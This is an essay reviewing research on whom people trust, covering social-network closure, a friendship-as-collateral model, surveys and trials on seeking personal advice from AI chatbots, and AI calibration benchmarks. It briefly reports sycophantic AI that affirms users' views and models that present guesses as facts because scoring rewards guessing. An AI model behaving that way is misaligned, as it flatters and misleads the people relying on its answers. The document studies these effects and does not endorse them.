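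James Coleman argued in 1988 that it is safer to trust people when there is closure, meaning that the people around them also know each other. His best-known example is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where merchants hand one another valuable stones to inspect, without a contract. A merchant who stole or swapped a stone would lose his family, religious and community ties as well as his customers, because the people in all of these groups know each other.

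Burt emphasised the benefits of looser networks. If all of Owen's friends know one another, they will mostly tell him the same things, whereas a friend from outside that group can tell him about a job that nobody else has mentioned. Burt was also sceptical that gossip makes people better informed. When he and Marc Knez studied managers at a technology company in the 1990s, they found that mutual contacts strengthened trust between colleagues who were already close and distrust between those who were not. He explained that people, out of politeness, tell stories that fit what the listener already seems to think. If Owen says that Ruth is reliable, Dele is more likely to mention the time she was right about the trains than the time she was wrong about the landlord, so Owen feels surer of Ruth without having learned much about her.

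Closure also makes confiding riskier. A friend who knows all of Owen's other friends can pass on his secrets to them as easily as his complaints, which may be one reason people take embarrassing problems to outsiders.

### Friendship as collateral

In *Trust and Social Collateral*, the economists Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) work out how much trust a set of friendships can support. They treat a friendship as collateral that a borrower can pledge, as a homeowner pledges a house. Every friendship has a value to the two people in it, and anyone who breaks a promise to a friend loses that friendship. They define the trust between two people as the value of the most expensive thing one could borrow from the other without a legal contract.

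In the simplest case, Ruth wants to borrow something from Owen and they have no mutual friends. If their friendship is worth £200 to each of them, Owen can safely lend her anything worth up to £200, because she would rather lose the friendship than return something worth more.

Now take four people. Tess, who sells cheese at the market, wants to borrow Owen's bicycle. She and Owen have never met, but both know Ruth and Dele, who don't know each other. The friendships have these values:

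| Friendship | Value |
|---|---|
| Tess and Ruth | £300 |
| Ruth and Owen | £400 |
| Tess and Dele | £200 |
| Dele and Owen | £100 |

Ruth and Dele can each vouch for part of the bicycle's value. If Tess keeps it, she will pay Ruth up to £300 to save their friendship, and Ruth will pass all of it on to Owen, because his friendship is worth £400 to her. Tess would pay Dele up to £200, but Dele would pass on only £100, because that is all Owen's friendship is worth to him. Each route can carry only as much as its weakest link:

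through Ruth: min(£300, £400) = £300

through Dele: min(£200, £100) = £100

total: £300 + £100 = £400

Owen can therefore lend Tess a bicycle worth up to £400, though he has never met her. Mathematicians call this total the maximum flow, because it is the most water that could run from Tess to Owen if the friendships were pipes with those capacities.

Suppose the bicycle were worth £500. Tess and Dele could agree to sell it and share the money. Tess would lose Ruth's friendship, worth £300, and Dele would lose Owen's, worth £100. They would give up £400 and gain £500, so Owen should refuse. Karlan and colleagues prove that in any network, some group that includes the borrower can profit by keeping the item whenever it is worth more than the maximum flow. When it is worth no more than that, there is an arrangement that no such group can profitably break.

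Closure raises the limit. If Ruth and Dele become friends, and their friendship is worth £100, Dele can pass another £100 of Tess's money to Owen through Ruth. The limit rises to £500, even though neither Tess nor Owen has made a new friend. A cousin in another town who would be furious with Tess for stealing would not raise the limit. The cousin has no friendship with Owen to lose, so Tess could offer the cousin a share.

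Karlan and colleagues use the model to reconcile Coleman with Burt. A closed network lets a person borrow valuable things from a few people, while a loose one lets them borrow less valuable things from many. Coleman's diamond merchants therefore need a closed network, but someone who mostly wants small favours or information does better with a wide range of acquaintances.

### What the researchers found in Peru

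To test the model, the team used a 2005 survey of 299 households in two poor communities on the edge of Lima. In the past year, 46% of the households had borrowed money from someone they knew. The team had data on 254 loans, which averaged about $23. They could not observe the value of a friendship directly, so they used the time two people spent together instead.

People tended to borrow from those with whom they had the strongest connections, as measured by the model. One additional strong route to a possible lender, whether direct or through a mutual friend, multiplied the chance of borrowing from that person by about 2.7. An additional medium route multiplied it by 1.44, and a weak one made no clear difference. Routes through mutual friends seemed to help almost as much as direct friendships. A route with one strong link and one medium link helped no more than a route with two medium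 links, as the model predicts.

This last result is the most convincing because it is harder to explain by kindness or by news travelling among friends. But the study could not rule out those explanations, and people may spend more time together because one has lent the other money.

A later experiment tested the threat of losing a friend more directly. J-PAL's *Valuing Trust in Shantytowns in Peru* describes a lender that offered loans to new clients if an existing client sponsored them. Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2011) found in *Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns* that borrowers with a friend as sponsor repaid less once the sponsor was no longer responsible for the debt. Releasing the sponsor made no difference when the two were not friends. Some borrowers therefore seem to have repaid because a friend would otherwise have had to pay, whether out of affection or fear of losing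 the friendship.

### From loans to reports

Karlan and colleagues also apply the model to one kind of testimony, job recommendations. Suppose a job is worth £2,000 more to a weak candidate than her best alternative. She could spend up to £2,000, in money or favours, on persuading a friend to praise her. The employer can believe the praise only if the friend would lose at least that much by misleading him.

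Ruth's report about the market works in a similar way. If the fruit seller's family offered her £50 to support their story, and Owen's friendship is worth £400 to her, she would be foolish to accept. But while everyone in the loan model can see whether the bicycle comes back, Owen might never find out that Ruth had lied. If she thought there was a 50% chance of his finding out, the expected cost of lying would be £200. At 10%, it would be only £40, and the £50 offer would become tempting. This makes Rini's worry about recordings more precise, because it shows that a friendship of the same value provides less security when a video can no longer expose a lie.

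The model leaves out honesty and affection, as its authors acknowledge. Most people in Ruth's position would refuse the £50 without calculating anything. In Baier's terms, someone who counts only on Ruth's fear of losing a friend is relying on her without trusting her. The model also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If a van blocked Ruth's view of the crate, she could be wrong about what happened however much she valued the friendship.

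### Predictions for an AI advisor

In Small's survey, knowledge or availability was the main reason for 35% of important conversations. An AI advisor is available at any hour, can offer some information on most subjects and has no personal stake in what the user tells it. Small's findings therefore suggest that people will readily confide in one and ask its advice. An AI advisor may be especially attractive for subjects that people avoid with those closest to them, and in those cases it need not replace anyone.

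A chatbot should help most when people have few experts among their friends. Wealthier and better-educated Americans are more likely to name confidants with professional expertise, partly because their friends and relatives more often have it. Someone whose sister is a doctor has less need to ask a chatbot about a rash. This is a prediction about who would benefit most, and those people may not be the ones who use chatbots most.

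Some conversations will be hard for an AI assistant to replace. About 8% of Small's respondents chose whom to talk to because the matter involved that person, as when a couple had to agree on how to share a bill. An assistant can help Owen plan such a conversation, but he still has to have it with the other person.

Dunbar's theory gives a less definite answer. Owen could add an assistant without dropping anybody, because it needs no upkeep, whereas a friend drifts away if he never rings. But talking to it takes hours, some of which he might otherwise have spent with Ruth.

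The reported decline in confidants since 1985 is weak evidence that people will turn to AI because they have nobody else, since much of it came from the way interviewers collected the answers. The standard survey question could also miss a shift to AI. Interviewers ask for "people", so someone who discussed their marriage with an AI assistant every night could truthfully say that they discussed important matters with nobody.

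Closure helps explain why people might like confiding in an assistant but have less assurance that what it tells them is true. The assistant and Owen have no mutual friends, so it is unlikely to tell Dele about Owen's debts, although the company that runs it may keep a record of what he said. It also has no reputation among his friends to lose if it misleads him.

In the model, the assistant's friendships with Owen and everyone else are worth £0 to the assistant. Ruth's recommendation doesn't change this, because the route through her is worth only the smaller of its two links, min(£0, £400) = £0. Her friendship with Owen secures an answer only if she vouches for that answer herself. The company's risk of losing customers may supply some of the missing penalty, but a single wrong answer to Owen will rarely drive many away.

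However, a source needs collateral only if it, or whoever controls it, could gain by misleading people. Nobody gains by telling Owen the wrong closing time for the chemist, so he can rely on the assistant's track record for closing times. He has more reason for caution if he asks which broadband company to choose and one of them pays the assistant's maker for every customer the assistant sends.

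## Whether AI advisors are entering that circle

Small's findings suggest that people will confide in AI advisors and ask them for advice, and in 2026 surveys many people report doing both. The surveys don't all measure the same thing, though, and people who write about them tend to call everything trust. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes research by the Knight Foundation and the polling company Ipsos. Its headline is based on the finding that 48% of high-school-aged chatbot users felt freer to speak to a chatbot than to the people in their lives. Owen might feel freer telling an assistant about his debts than telling Ruth, and still take Ruth's word about the market.

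Four measures need to be kept apart:

- Use: Owen asks the assistant a question.
- Stated trust: Owen tells a pollster that he has confidence in its answers.
- Comfort in asking: Owen would not be embarrassed to raise the subject with it.
- Acting on advice: Owen does something because of its answer, such as complaining to the council about the warden.

The strongest evidence that someone counts a source among the few they trust is that they act on its advice about something important without checking it first. Merely using an AI assistant is the weakest evidence, because a person can ask it a question and ignore the answer.

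### How many people ask AI for personal advice

Forty-nine percent of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use one every day, according to a Pew survey described in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). Far fewer use one for conversations they might have with a confidant. One in ten use chatbots for emotional support and a smaller share for companionship, according to the same February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026).

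In Britain, estimates of how many people seek personal advice from chatbots depend heavily on the question asked. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults for the comparison site Uswitch in July 2026, and 43% had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Opinium also surveyed 2,000 adults for a briefing that the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, published in October, and 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026).

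The two figures probably differ because the polls counted different people, not because half of these users gave up within three months. Uswitch counted anyone who had ever asked about something personal, most often health, money or career. The Social Market Foundation's figure seems to cover people who currently consult chatbots on personal or relationship matters. Someone who once asked whether to fix their mortgage rate would count in the Uswitch poll but probably not in the other.

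The same problem makes it hard to measure growth. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* (2025) found that 18% of people had used AI for advice on personal problems. That is close to the Social Market Foundation's 21%, but Ipsos asked whether people had ever done this and the Foundation apparently asked about current use, so personal use may have grown more than the two figures suggest.

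In the Social Market Foundation's poll, 42% of Generation Z adults, who are in their late teens or twenties, consulted AI on personal or relationship matters, twice the rate for all adults.

### Using a source without trusting it much

Gallup's survey on financial advice measured both people's use of sources and their stated trust in them, and the two did not match. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 73% had researched online themselves, 35% had asked family members, 32% a professional adviser and 23% friends, and 18% had used an AI tool.

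Gallup also asked all the adults how much confidence they had in each source's expertise at managing money. Financial advisers ranked highest, with 79% expressing at least some confidence in them. No more than 30% had at least some confidence in AI, and 3% had a great deal. Among millennials, one of the generations most likely to use AI for this purpose, 36% had at least some confidence in it.

The sample came from a panel that Gallup recruits at random. Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It* (2026) gives its size as 5,075 adults aged 21 and over, questioned between 20 March and 6 April. Gallup ran the study with Edward Jones, a financial services firm that has an interest in the finding that people trust financial advisers.

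Surveys on health show the same gap. Healthcare Dive reports on a Pew survey in which more than 20% of Americans got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, but only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate. Nearly half called them very convenient. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that in a later survey, from June, nearly all the people who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. People can find an answer helpful without being sure it is right, for example because it tells them what to ask their doctor.

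People may also use a source they don't trust because they expect to notice its mistakes. KFF, a health research organisation, found that 29% of Americans used AI for health information or advice at least monthly. ABC News reports that 56% of these users were confident they could tell true information from false. They may be wrong, but someone who expects to sort good answers from bad ones has less need to trust the source.

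In Baier's terms, these people rely on chatbots without necessarily trusting anyone's good will. They also seem to doubt the companies' good will. In a June CNN poll, which ABC News also describes, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

### When pollsters compare AI with friends

AI does much better in surveys that ask its users to compare it with people they know. In the Social Market Foundation's poll, 54% of those who used AI for personal advice said it was more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% said it was equally helpful. In Uswitch's poll, 48% of those who had asked a chatbot for personal advice trusted its advice at least as much as a friend's or relative's.

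These results are compatible with Gallup's. Gallup asked everyone, while these two questions went only to people who ask an AI for personal advice, and those who found it useless have presumably stopped. If 21% of British adults use AI for personal guidance and 54% of those find it more helpful than friends and family, that is about 11% of all adults. The 54% comes from only about 420 people, so the margin of error from sampling alone is around five percentage points.

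Being helpful is also different from being trustworthy. If Owen is angry with his brother, an assistant that helps him write a calm message may be more helpful than Ruth, who tells him he started the argument, even if she is right. Uswitch's 48% also includes people who trust a chatbot and their friends equally, and they have no reason to drop either.

Pollsters would learn more by asking what people do when a human source and an AI tool disagree. AdviceUK, which represents free advice services, came close to this in a national poll it commissioned in September. Its report *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) says that 47% of British adults would follow a free, independent advice service if an AI tool contradicted it, while 12% would follow the AI. The remaining 41% did not choose either. Yet 35% had asked an AI tool about the sort of problem these services handle, such as housing, benefits,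 money or the law.

AdviceUK has an obvious interest in this result, and people's guesses about what they would do are weaker evidence than their actual behaviour. Some of its other questions were also worded to encourage agreement, such as the statement that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems, which 81% accepted. Still, a gap of 47% to 12% is wide. But the question was about trained advisers, and nobody seems to have asked it about friends.

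### Acting on the advice

Uswitch's poll comes closest to measuring whether chatbots have joined the small circle of sources people trust. It found that 18% of British adults, and 40% of Generation Z, had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without getting a second opinion. Since 43% of adults had asked for such advice, roughly two in five of those who asked had done this at some point.

However, a single occasion is enough to count someone in the 18%, and it may have been trivial. The figure would include someone who followed a chatbot's suggestion about what to wear to an interview as well as someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice. People also often act on a friend's advice without a second opinion, and the poll has no comparable figure for friends.

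The same is true of the poll's most alarming result. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) asked 837 people who had turned to AI for advice whether wrong advice from a chatbot had ever caused them a real problem. Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were not sure. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset, followed by losing money. We cannot tell whether the people who had problems would have been better off asking a friend without knowing how many people have suffered from a friend's bad advice. Uswitch helps people choose broadband and other services, so it may gain if they are wary of asking a chatbot instead.

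In a British survey of 750 people, Bennett School (2025) found that about one in five had, at least once, taken relationship or dating advice from an AI chatbot over advice from a therapist or trusted friend. This survey question is more informative than most because it concerns a choice between sources. But the result shows only that these people chose the AI's advice at least once. Someone who ignored a friend's view of a new boyfriend may still ask that friend for advice about everything else.

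People's reports that they followed advice are also weaker evidence than an experiment, because people may remember advice they agreed with as advice they followed. If Owen had already decided to apply for a new job before the assistant encouraged him, he might sincerely say he acted on its advice, although he would have applied anyway.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Google DeepMind researchers on how people's attitudes change when they repeatedly take personal problems to an AI. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. On one day they described what a healthy relationship meant to them, and on another they considered their boundaries with someone in their life.

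The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version remembered nothing from one day to the next. The second received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand about their personality, values, health and recent life events.

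Before and after the five days, participants rated on a seven-point scale how comfortable they would be asking for advice on personal issues from a friend, an acquaintance, an expert such as a therapist, and an AI chatbot. Afterwards they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. Adjusted for their earlier answers, ratings for friends were 0.62 points lower than the chatbot's, those for experts 0.66 points lower and those for acquaintances 1.26 points lower.

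The question about AI changed between the two surveys, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that AI is entering the circle. Participants first answered about AI chatbots in general, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and at the end about the chatbot they had been using all week. The questions about people stayed general. Someone may well be more comfortable with a chatbot they have just used for five days than with an imaginary therapist, and they might have become just as comfortable with a real therapist after five sessions.

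The trial also found that participants who used the control version or the version that remembered past conversations became less comfortable asking humans for advice. There was no comparison group that didn't use AI, so part of this drop may have come from the topics discussed. On the day about boundaries, for example, the suggested topics included a relationship that often drained the participant's energy, and thinking about that for an hour or two might make anyone less willing to ask people for help.

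The comparison between versions is more reliable, because all three groups had the same topics. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire were about 0.3 points more comfortable asking experts than those who used the control version. They were also more comfortable asking friends, but that difference could more easily have been due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a large file of facts about its user seems more like a machine, and therefore less like a substitute for a person, than one that recalls yesterday's conversation. They did not test this explanation. Still, the trial indicates that a chatbot's design can affect how willing its users are to ask human experts.

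Otherwise, personalisation mattered less than many people would expect. Over the week, participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and more useful, at about the same rate whether or not it had information about them. On the first day, people with either personalised version were less inclined to act on the chatbot's advice than people with the control version. This gap narrowed over the week for those whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers. Memory may have led people to disclose more. The number of personal statements in their conversations rose faster when the chatbot had access to earlier sessions, although participants in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did.

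Participants also became slightly more likely to say they would act on the day's advice, by an average of 0.08 points per day on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not check whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice.

The researchers measured over-reliance with a task unrelated to relationships. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and could earn up to $4 for physically possible ones. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of which the researchers classed as impossible, such as extending a wifi signal or slicing bread. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more from the possible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons.

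The paperclip task is weak evidence of whether people over-rely on relationship advice. People can easily work out that a paperclip will not slice a loaf, but not whether their sister will forgive them. Some of the "impossible" suggestions are also debatable, since a resourceful person might well use a paperclip to start a fire or pick a lock.

### Does talking to AI make people less satisfying?

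A chatbot could weaken someone's circle without replacing anyone in it, by making conversations with friends seem more tiring. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and others, who found that repeated contact with sycophantic AI, which tends to affirm what its users already think, made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Ibrahim also worked on the DeepMind trial, so the two research teams overlap.

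The results point the same way. A friend who sometimes disagrees, gets tired or wants to talk about her own week may compare badly with a chatbot that does none of these things. But Ibrahim's finding is about sycophantic AI, and a chatbot that disagreed more often might not have the same effect. The finding also concerns satisfaction rather than trust. Owen could enjoy talking to Ruth less than he used to and still believe her when she tells him what happened at the market.

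The public also has doubts about using AI for company. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports Pew's June survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness and 19% thought they did more to help. The survey asked for opinions about the effects on other people, so it shows how acceptable the practice is rather than what it does.

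Such opinions can change quickly with experience. After five days in the DeepMind trial, participants were more willing to call it acceptable to share intimate information with AI, be friends with it and seek care from it. The change was smallest for seeking advice. Again, the trial had no group without AI, and people who have just spent a week doing something have a reason to call it acceptable.

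### AI against a human stranger

Surveys and comfort ratings don't show whether a more trusted advisor has more influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. About 150 of the 572 participants served as human advisors. The rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give, if they won, to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets.

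Some of them first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), others discussed it with a human participant, and a third group decided without advice. Those who received advice stated a provisional amount before the chat and a final one afterwards. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a human or an AI.

Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the humans, with averages of 5.64 and 4.35 out of 7. The gap was almost as large as the typical spread in the ratings (d = 0.92). Participants also found the AI more rational and more convincing, and thought its advice was better.

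The trustworthiness score averaged four questions: whether the advisor consistently gave its best answer, was honest, was competent, and was loyal to the participant and had their interests at heart. The last is close to what Baier means by good will. Everyone who talked to the AI knew it was an AI, so some people may have believed a program had good will towards them. We can't tell how many from the average, because a high score for competence could have offset a low one for loyalty.

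Yet average donations were similar, at £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis found the results about five times as likely if AI and human advice had equal effects as if they had different ones. The evidence that AI advice had the same effect as no advice was weaker, with a ratio of about 2.4. The AI might therefore have reduced donations by a few pounds without the study reliably detecting it.

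Part of the explanation is that the two kinds of advisor recommended almost the same thing. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The AI adapted to the person it was talking to. When the researchers instead asked it directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. Participants had also largely made up their minds beforehand, and the amount they first named strongly predicted the amount they finally chose.

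So a person can rate an advisor highly and do what they were going to do anyway, which is a reason to be cautious about every survey that measures only stated trust. Trust in AI may still affect other decisions, though. How much to give away depends mostly on what a person values, and an advisor can offer few facts that would settle it. But if Owen asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, the answer can determine what he does.

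Other experiments on AI and generosity have had different results. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan, in which people playing economic games preferred human advice and were more generous after receiving it than after AI advice. Such studies mostly gave people fixed advice, while Maier's participants could ask questions and argue. An AI may do better in a long conversation because it can keep producing reasons and facts for as long as anyone wants them.

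The AI was also compared with weak human advisors. They were anonymous strangers from an online panel who contributed about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525, and they were much less likely to share facts about the charity or explain their recommendations. Owen would probably trust a well-informed assistant more than a stranger who gave a brief, unexplained answer, but that doesn't show how he would choose between the assistant and Ruth.

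Only 64% of the people who had a human advisor believed that they were talking to a human, even though the researchers had told them so. When Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed their advisor was human, the AI was still rated much more trustworthy, so the doubts do not explain the ratings. But if over a third of people suspect that a real person in a chat window is a machine, a friend who wants to be believed may do better to phone or visit than to type.

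### Alongside people or in place of them

Most people seem to be adding AI to the sources of health information they already had. In a KFF poll from February, about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about three in ten had sought it from AI, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Most adults clearly still consult professionals, though these figures can't show whether AI users see their doctors less often than they used to.

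Friendship among young people looks similar. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 93% reported at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes a 404 Media report. Since only 7% lacked a strong in-person friendship, at least 26% had both, or about four in five of those with an AI companion. An AI companion may still take up time that would have gone to a friend, but a single survey cannot show this.

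Some people report that AI has brought them closer to others. In Uswitch's poll, 21% of users said they had opened up to friends and family more since turning to AI, and 16% said they had done so less. Rehearsing a confession with a chatbot may make it easier to tell a relative. But people are poor judges of what caused a change in their own habits, and the 16% who confide in others less are still a lot of people.

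There is better evidence that people are telling AI their secrets. The poll found that 17% of British adults, and 35% of those under 35, had told an AI something they had never told another person. People's reasons included that it was always available, private and unlikely to judge them, and 14% mentioned that it wouldn't gossip. This fits Small's finding that people often avoid discussing a difficult subject with those closest to them. Without AI, many would probably have told no one, or a stranger at the hair salon, rather than a friend.

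AI can also replace a professional the person could not have seen anyway. AdviceUK found that 31% of people who had sought free, independent advice had failed to get it, were still waiting for it or had waited more than a month for it on at least one issue. In Uswitch's poll, people who would take a chatbot's advice over a qualified professional's often gave speed or cost as the reason. They may be choosing between a chatbot now and an adviser in six weeks, so their choice is weak evidence of whom they would believe if both were available.

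Gallup's financial survey allows a rough test of whether AI is filling this kind of gap. It sorted people by whether their finances supported the life they wanted, and compared where those who had sought guidance in the past year had gone for it:

| Source of guidance | Financially stressed | Financially fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 43% | 19% |
| Friends | 28% | 13% |
| AI tools | 21% | 15% |
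| Professional adviser | 14% | 60% |

People under financial stress were far less likely to have seen an adviser and only slightly more likely to have used AI. They mostly asked family and friends. This partly supports the prediction that people with few experts around them have the most to gain from a chatbot, but most of them were not using one for this purpose in early 2026.

To test displacement directly, a survey could ask people the General Social Survey's question about important matters, let them name an AI, and ask them again a year later to see whether an AI had joined the list and whether a human had dropped off it. No national survey seems to have done this yet. The most likely outcome is that AI advisors will enter many people's circles for particular topics, especially health, money and problems that are embarrassing to raise with a friend, and that most of these people will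 keep their human confidants. Replacement is more likely for a minority, perhaps including some of the one in nine British adults who already find AI more helpful than friends and family. Young people use AI more on every measure, but it isn't clear whether they will keep these habits as they grow older and have spouses, doctors and accountants to ask.

### Whose account would people believe?

Almost all of this evidence is about confiding and taking advice, whereas Owen, at the market, wants to know what happened. There appears to be no study of whom people believe when a recording they can't verify, a friend's account and an AI's account of the same event conflict.

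A simple experiment could test whether doubt about a recording leads people to trust a friend or an AI more. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends and show one friend in each pair a staged scuffle. The other would watch a clip of it, hear the friend's account, read a conflicting one from an AI, and then bet money on what had happened. Half of the people betting would get proof that the clip was genuine, and the researchers would tell the rest that anyone could have faked it. The researchers would then compare the two groups' bets.

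People who stop trusting recordings may rely on people they know, especially a friend who was there, or they may turn to an AI because it can search hundreds of sources and seems to have no side in the dispute. The human advisors in Maier's experiment knew nothing about the charity that the AI didn't know, whereas Ruth, unlike the assistant, saw the scuffle. The experiment's trust ratings, which might seem to favour the AI, therefore may not show whom people would trust in a case like Ruth's.

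## Calibration: matching trust to reliability

Listeners are well calibrated when they trust a source as much as its accuracy warrants. A source can also be well or poorly calibrated, depending on how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If Ruth is calibrated, about 80% of the things she says she is 80% sure of should turn out to be true. She doesn't have to know much to be calibrated. If she picks the right bus to the hospital only half the time, she is still calibrated as long as she says she is only 50% sure.

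A listener is calibrated if his trust in a source matches the source's reliability on each topic. If Ruth is usually right about train times and often wrong about medicine, Owen should believe her more readily about trains.

Either kind of calibration can exist without the other:

| Who is calibrated | What the source does | What Owen does |
|---|---|---|
| Only the source | Ruth says she is 60% sure, and is right 60% of the time when she says so | Treats everything she says as certain |
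| Only the listener | Dele sounds certain about everything, but is right 90% of the time about football and 50% about politics | Believes him about football and gives his political claims even odds |

Ruth's careful hedging is wasted on Owen here, while Dele's overconfidence does little harm because Owen knows about it.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of a source's calibration is its expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers collect many answers with a confidence attached to each, and sort them into bins, such as all the answers with a confidence between 80% and 90%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

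ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose Owen's assistant answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so its confidence is off by nine percentage points on average.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a source's confidence is useful. The assistant got 69 of the 100 questions right. If it had said "69%" every time, its ECE would have been zero, but Owen would have had no idea which answers to check. Researchers also measure discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

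The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence will score about 0.19.

### How well calibrated are the leading models?

The best models are now about as well calibrated as a careful person, at least on short questions with a fixed set of answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. For each question, the models had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable,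 such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

| | Share right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, mostly gave confidence levels that were either no better than a guess or at least 80%, and these had little to do with whether it was right. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by guessing at random and stating their confidence as chance. A user who has learned to trust one model's confidence therefore can't assume that another model's is as reliable, even if both come from the same company.

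Results also vary with the task. On a test of filling gaps in mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best models it tested. But GPT-5.2's error was below 0.01 when it expressed the highest level of confidence.

All these models have successors. *All evaluations*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers newer models, but it measures whether they decline questions they can't answer correctly, not their stated confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most factual questions correctly (79%). Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest "hallucination rate", giving a wrong answer instead of declining on 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third on this measure with 8%,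 presumably because it declines so often. A model that answers more questions correctly isn't necessarily more likely to decline the rest.

Models present guesses as facts partly because of how developers score them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the leaderboard's test, points out that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

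Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that some training methods make calibration worse because they, too, reward only right answers. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" may make it withhold answers it would have got right, but training it only on correct answers teaches it to guess. Hu and colleagues also count poor judgement about when to use a tool as miscalibration. If Owen asks when the chemist closes, an overconfident assistant will answer without checking the chemist's website.

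### What models know and what users think they know

Even a well-calibrated model is of limited use if its users can't tell how confident it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this problem in about 300 people. They used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which ordinary users don't see. Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

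The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The same was true of participants' estimates only 59% to 60% of the time, which is not far above chance. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The models' explanations did not convey all the information about reliability that was present in their internal confidence.

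In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Owen therefore has reason to be careful when his assistant gives him four paragraphs about the scuffle and Ruth gives him two sentences.

People were also much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This analysis was done after the experiment, and no participant used an assistant that always hedged appropriately, but the result suggests that simple phrases would help.

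In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but didn't make their answers right more often. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps someone who can look it up or ask somebody else.

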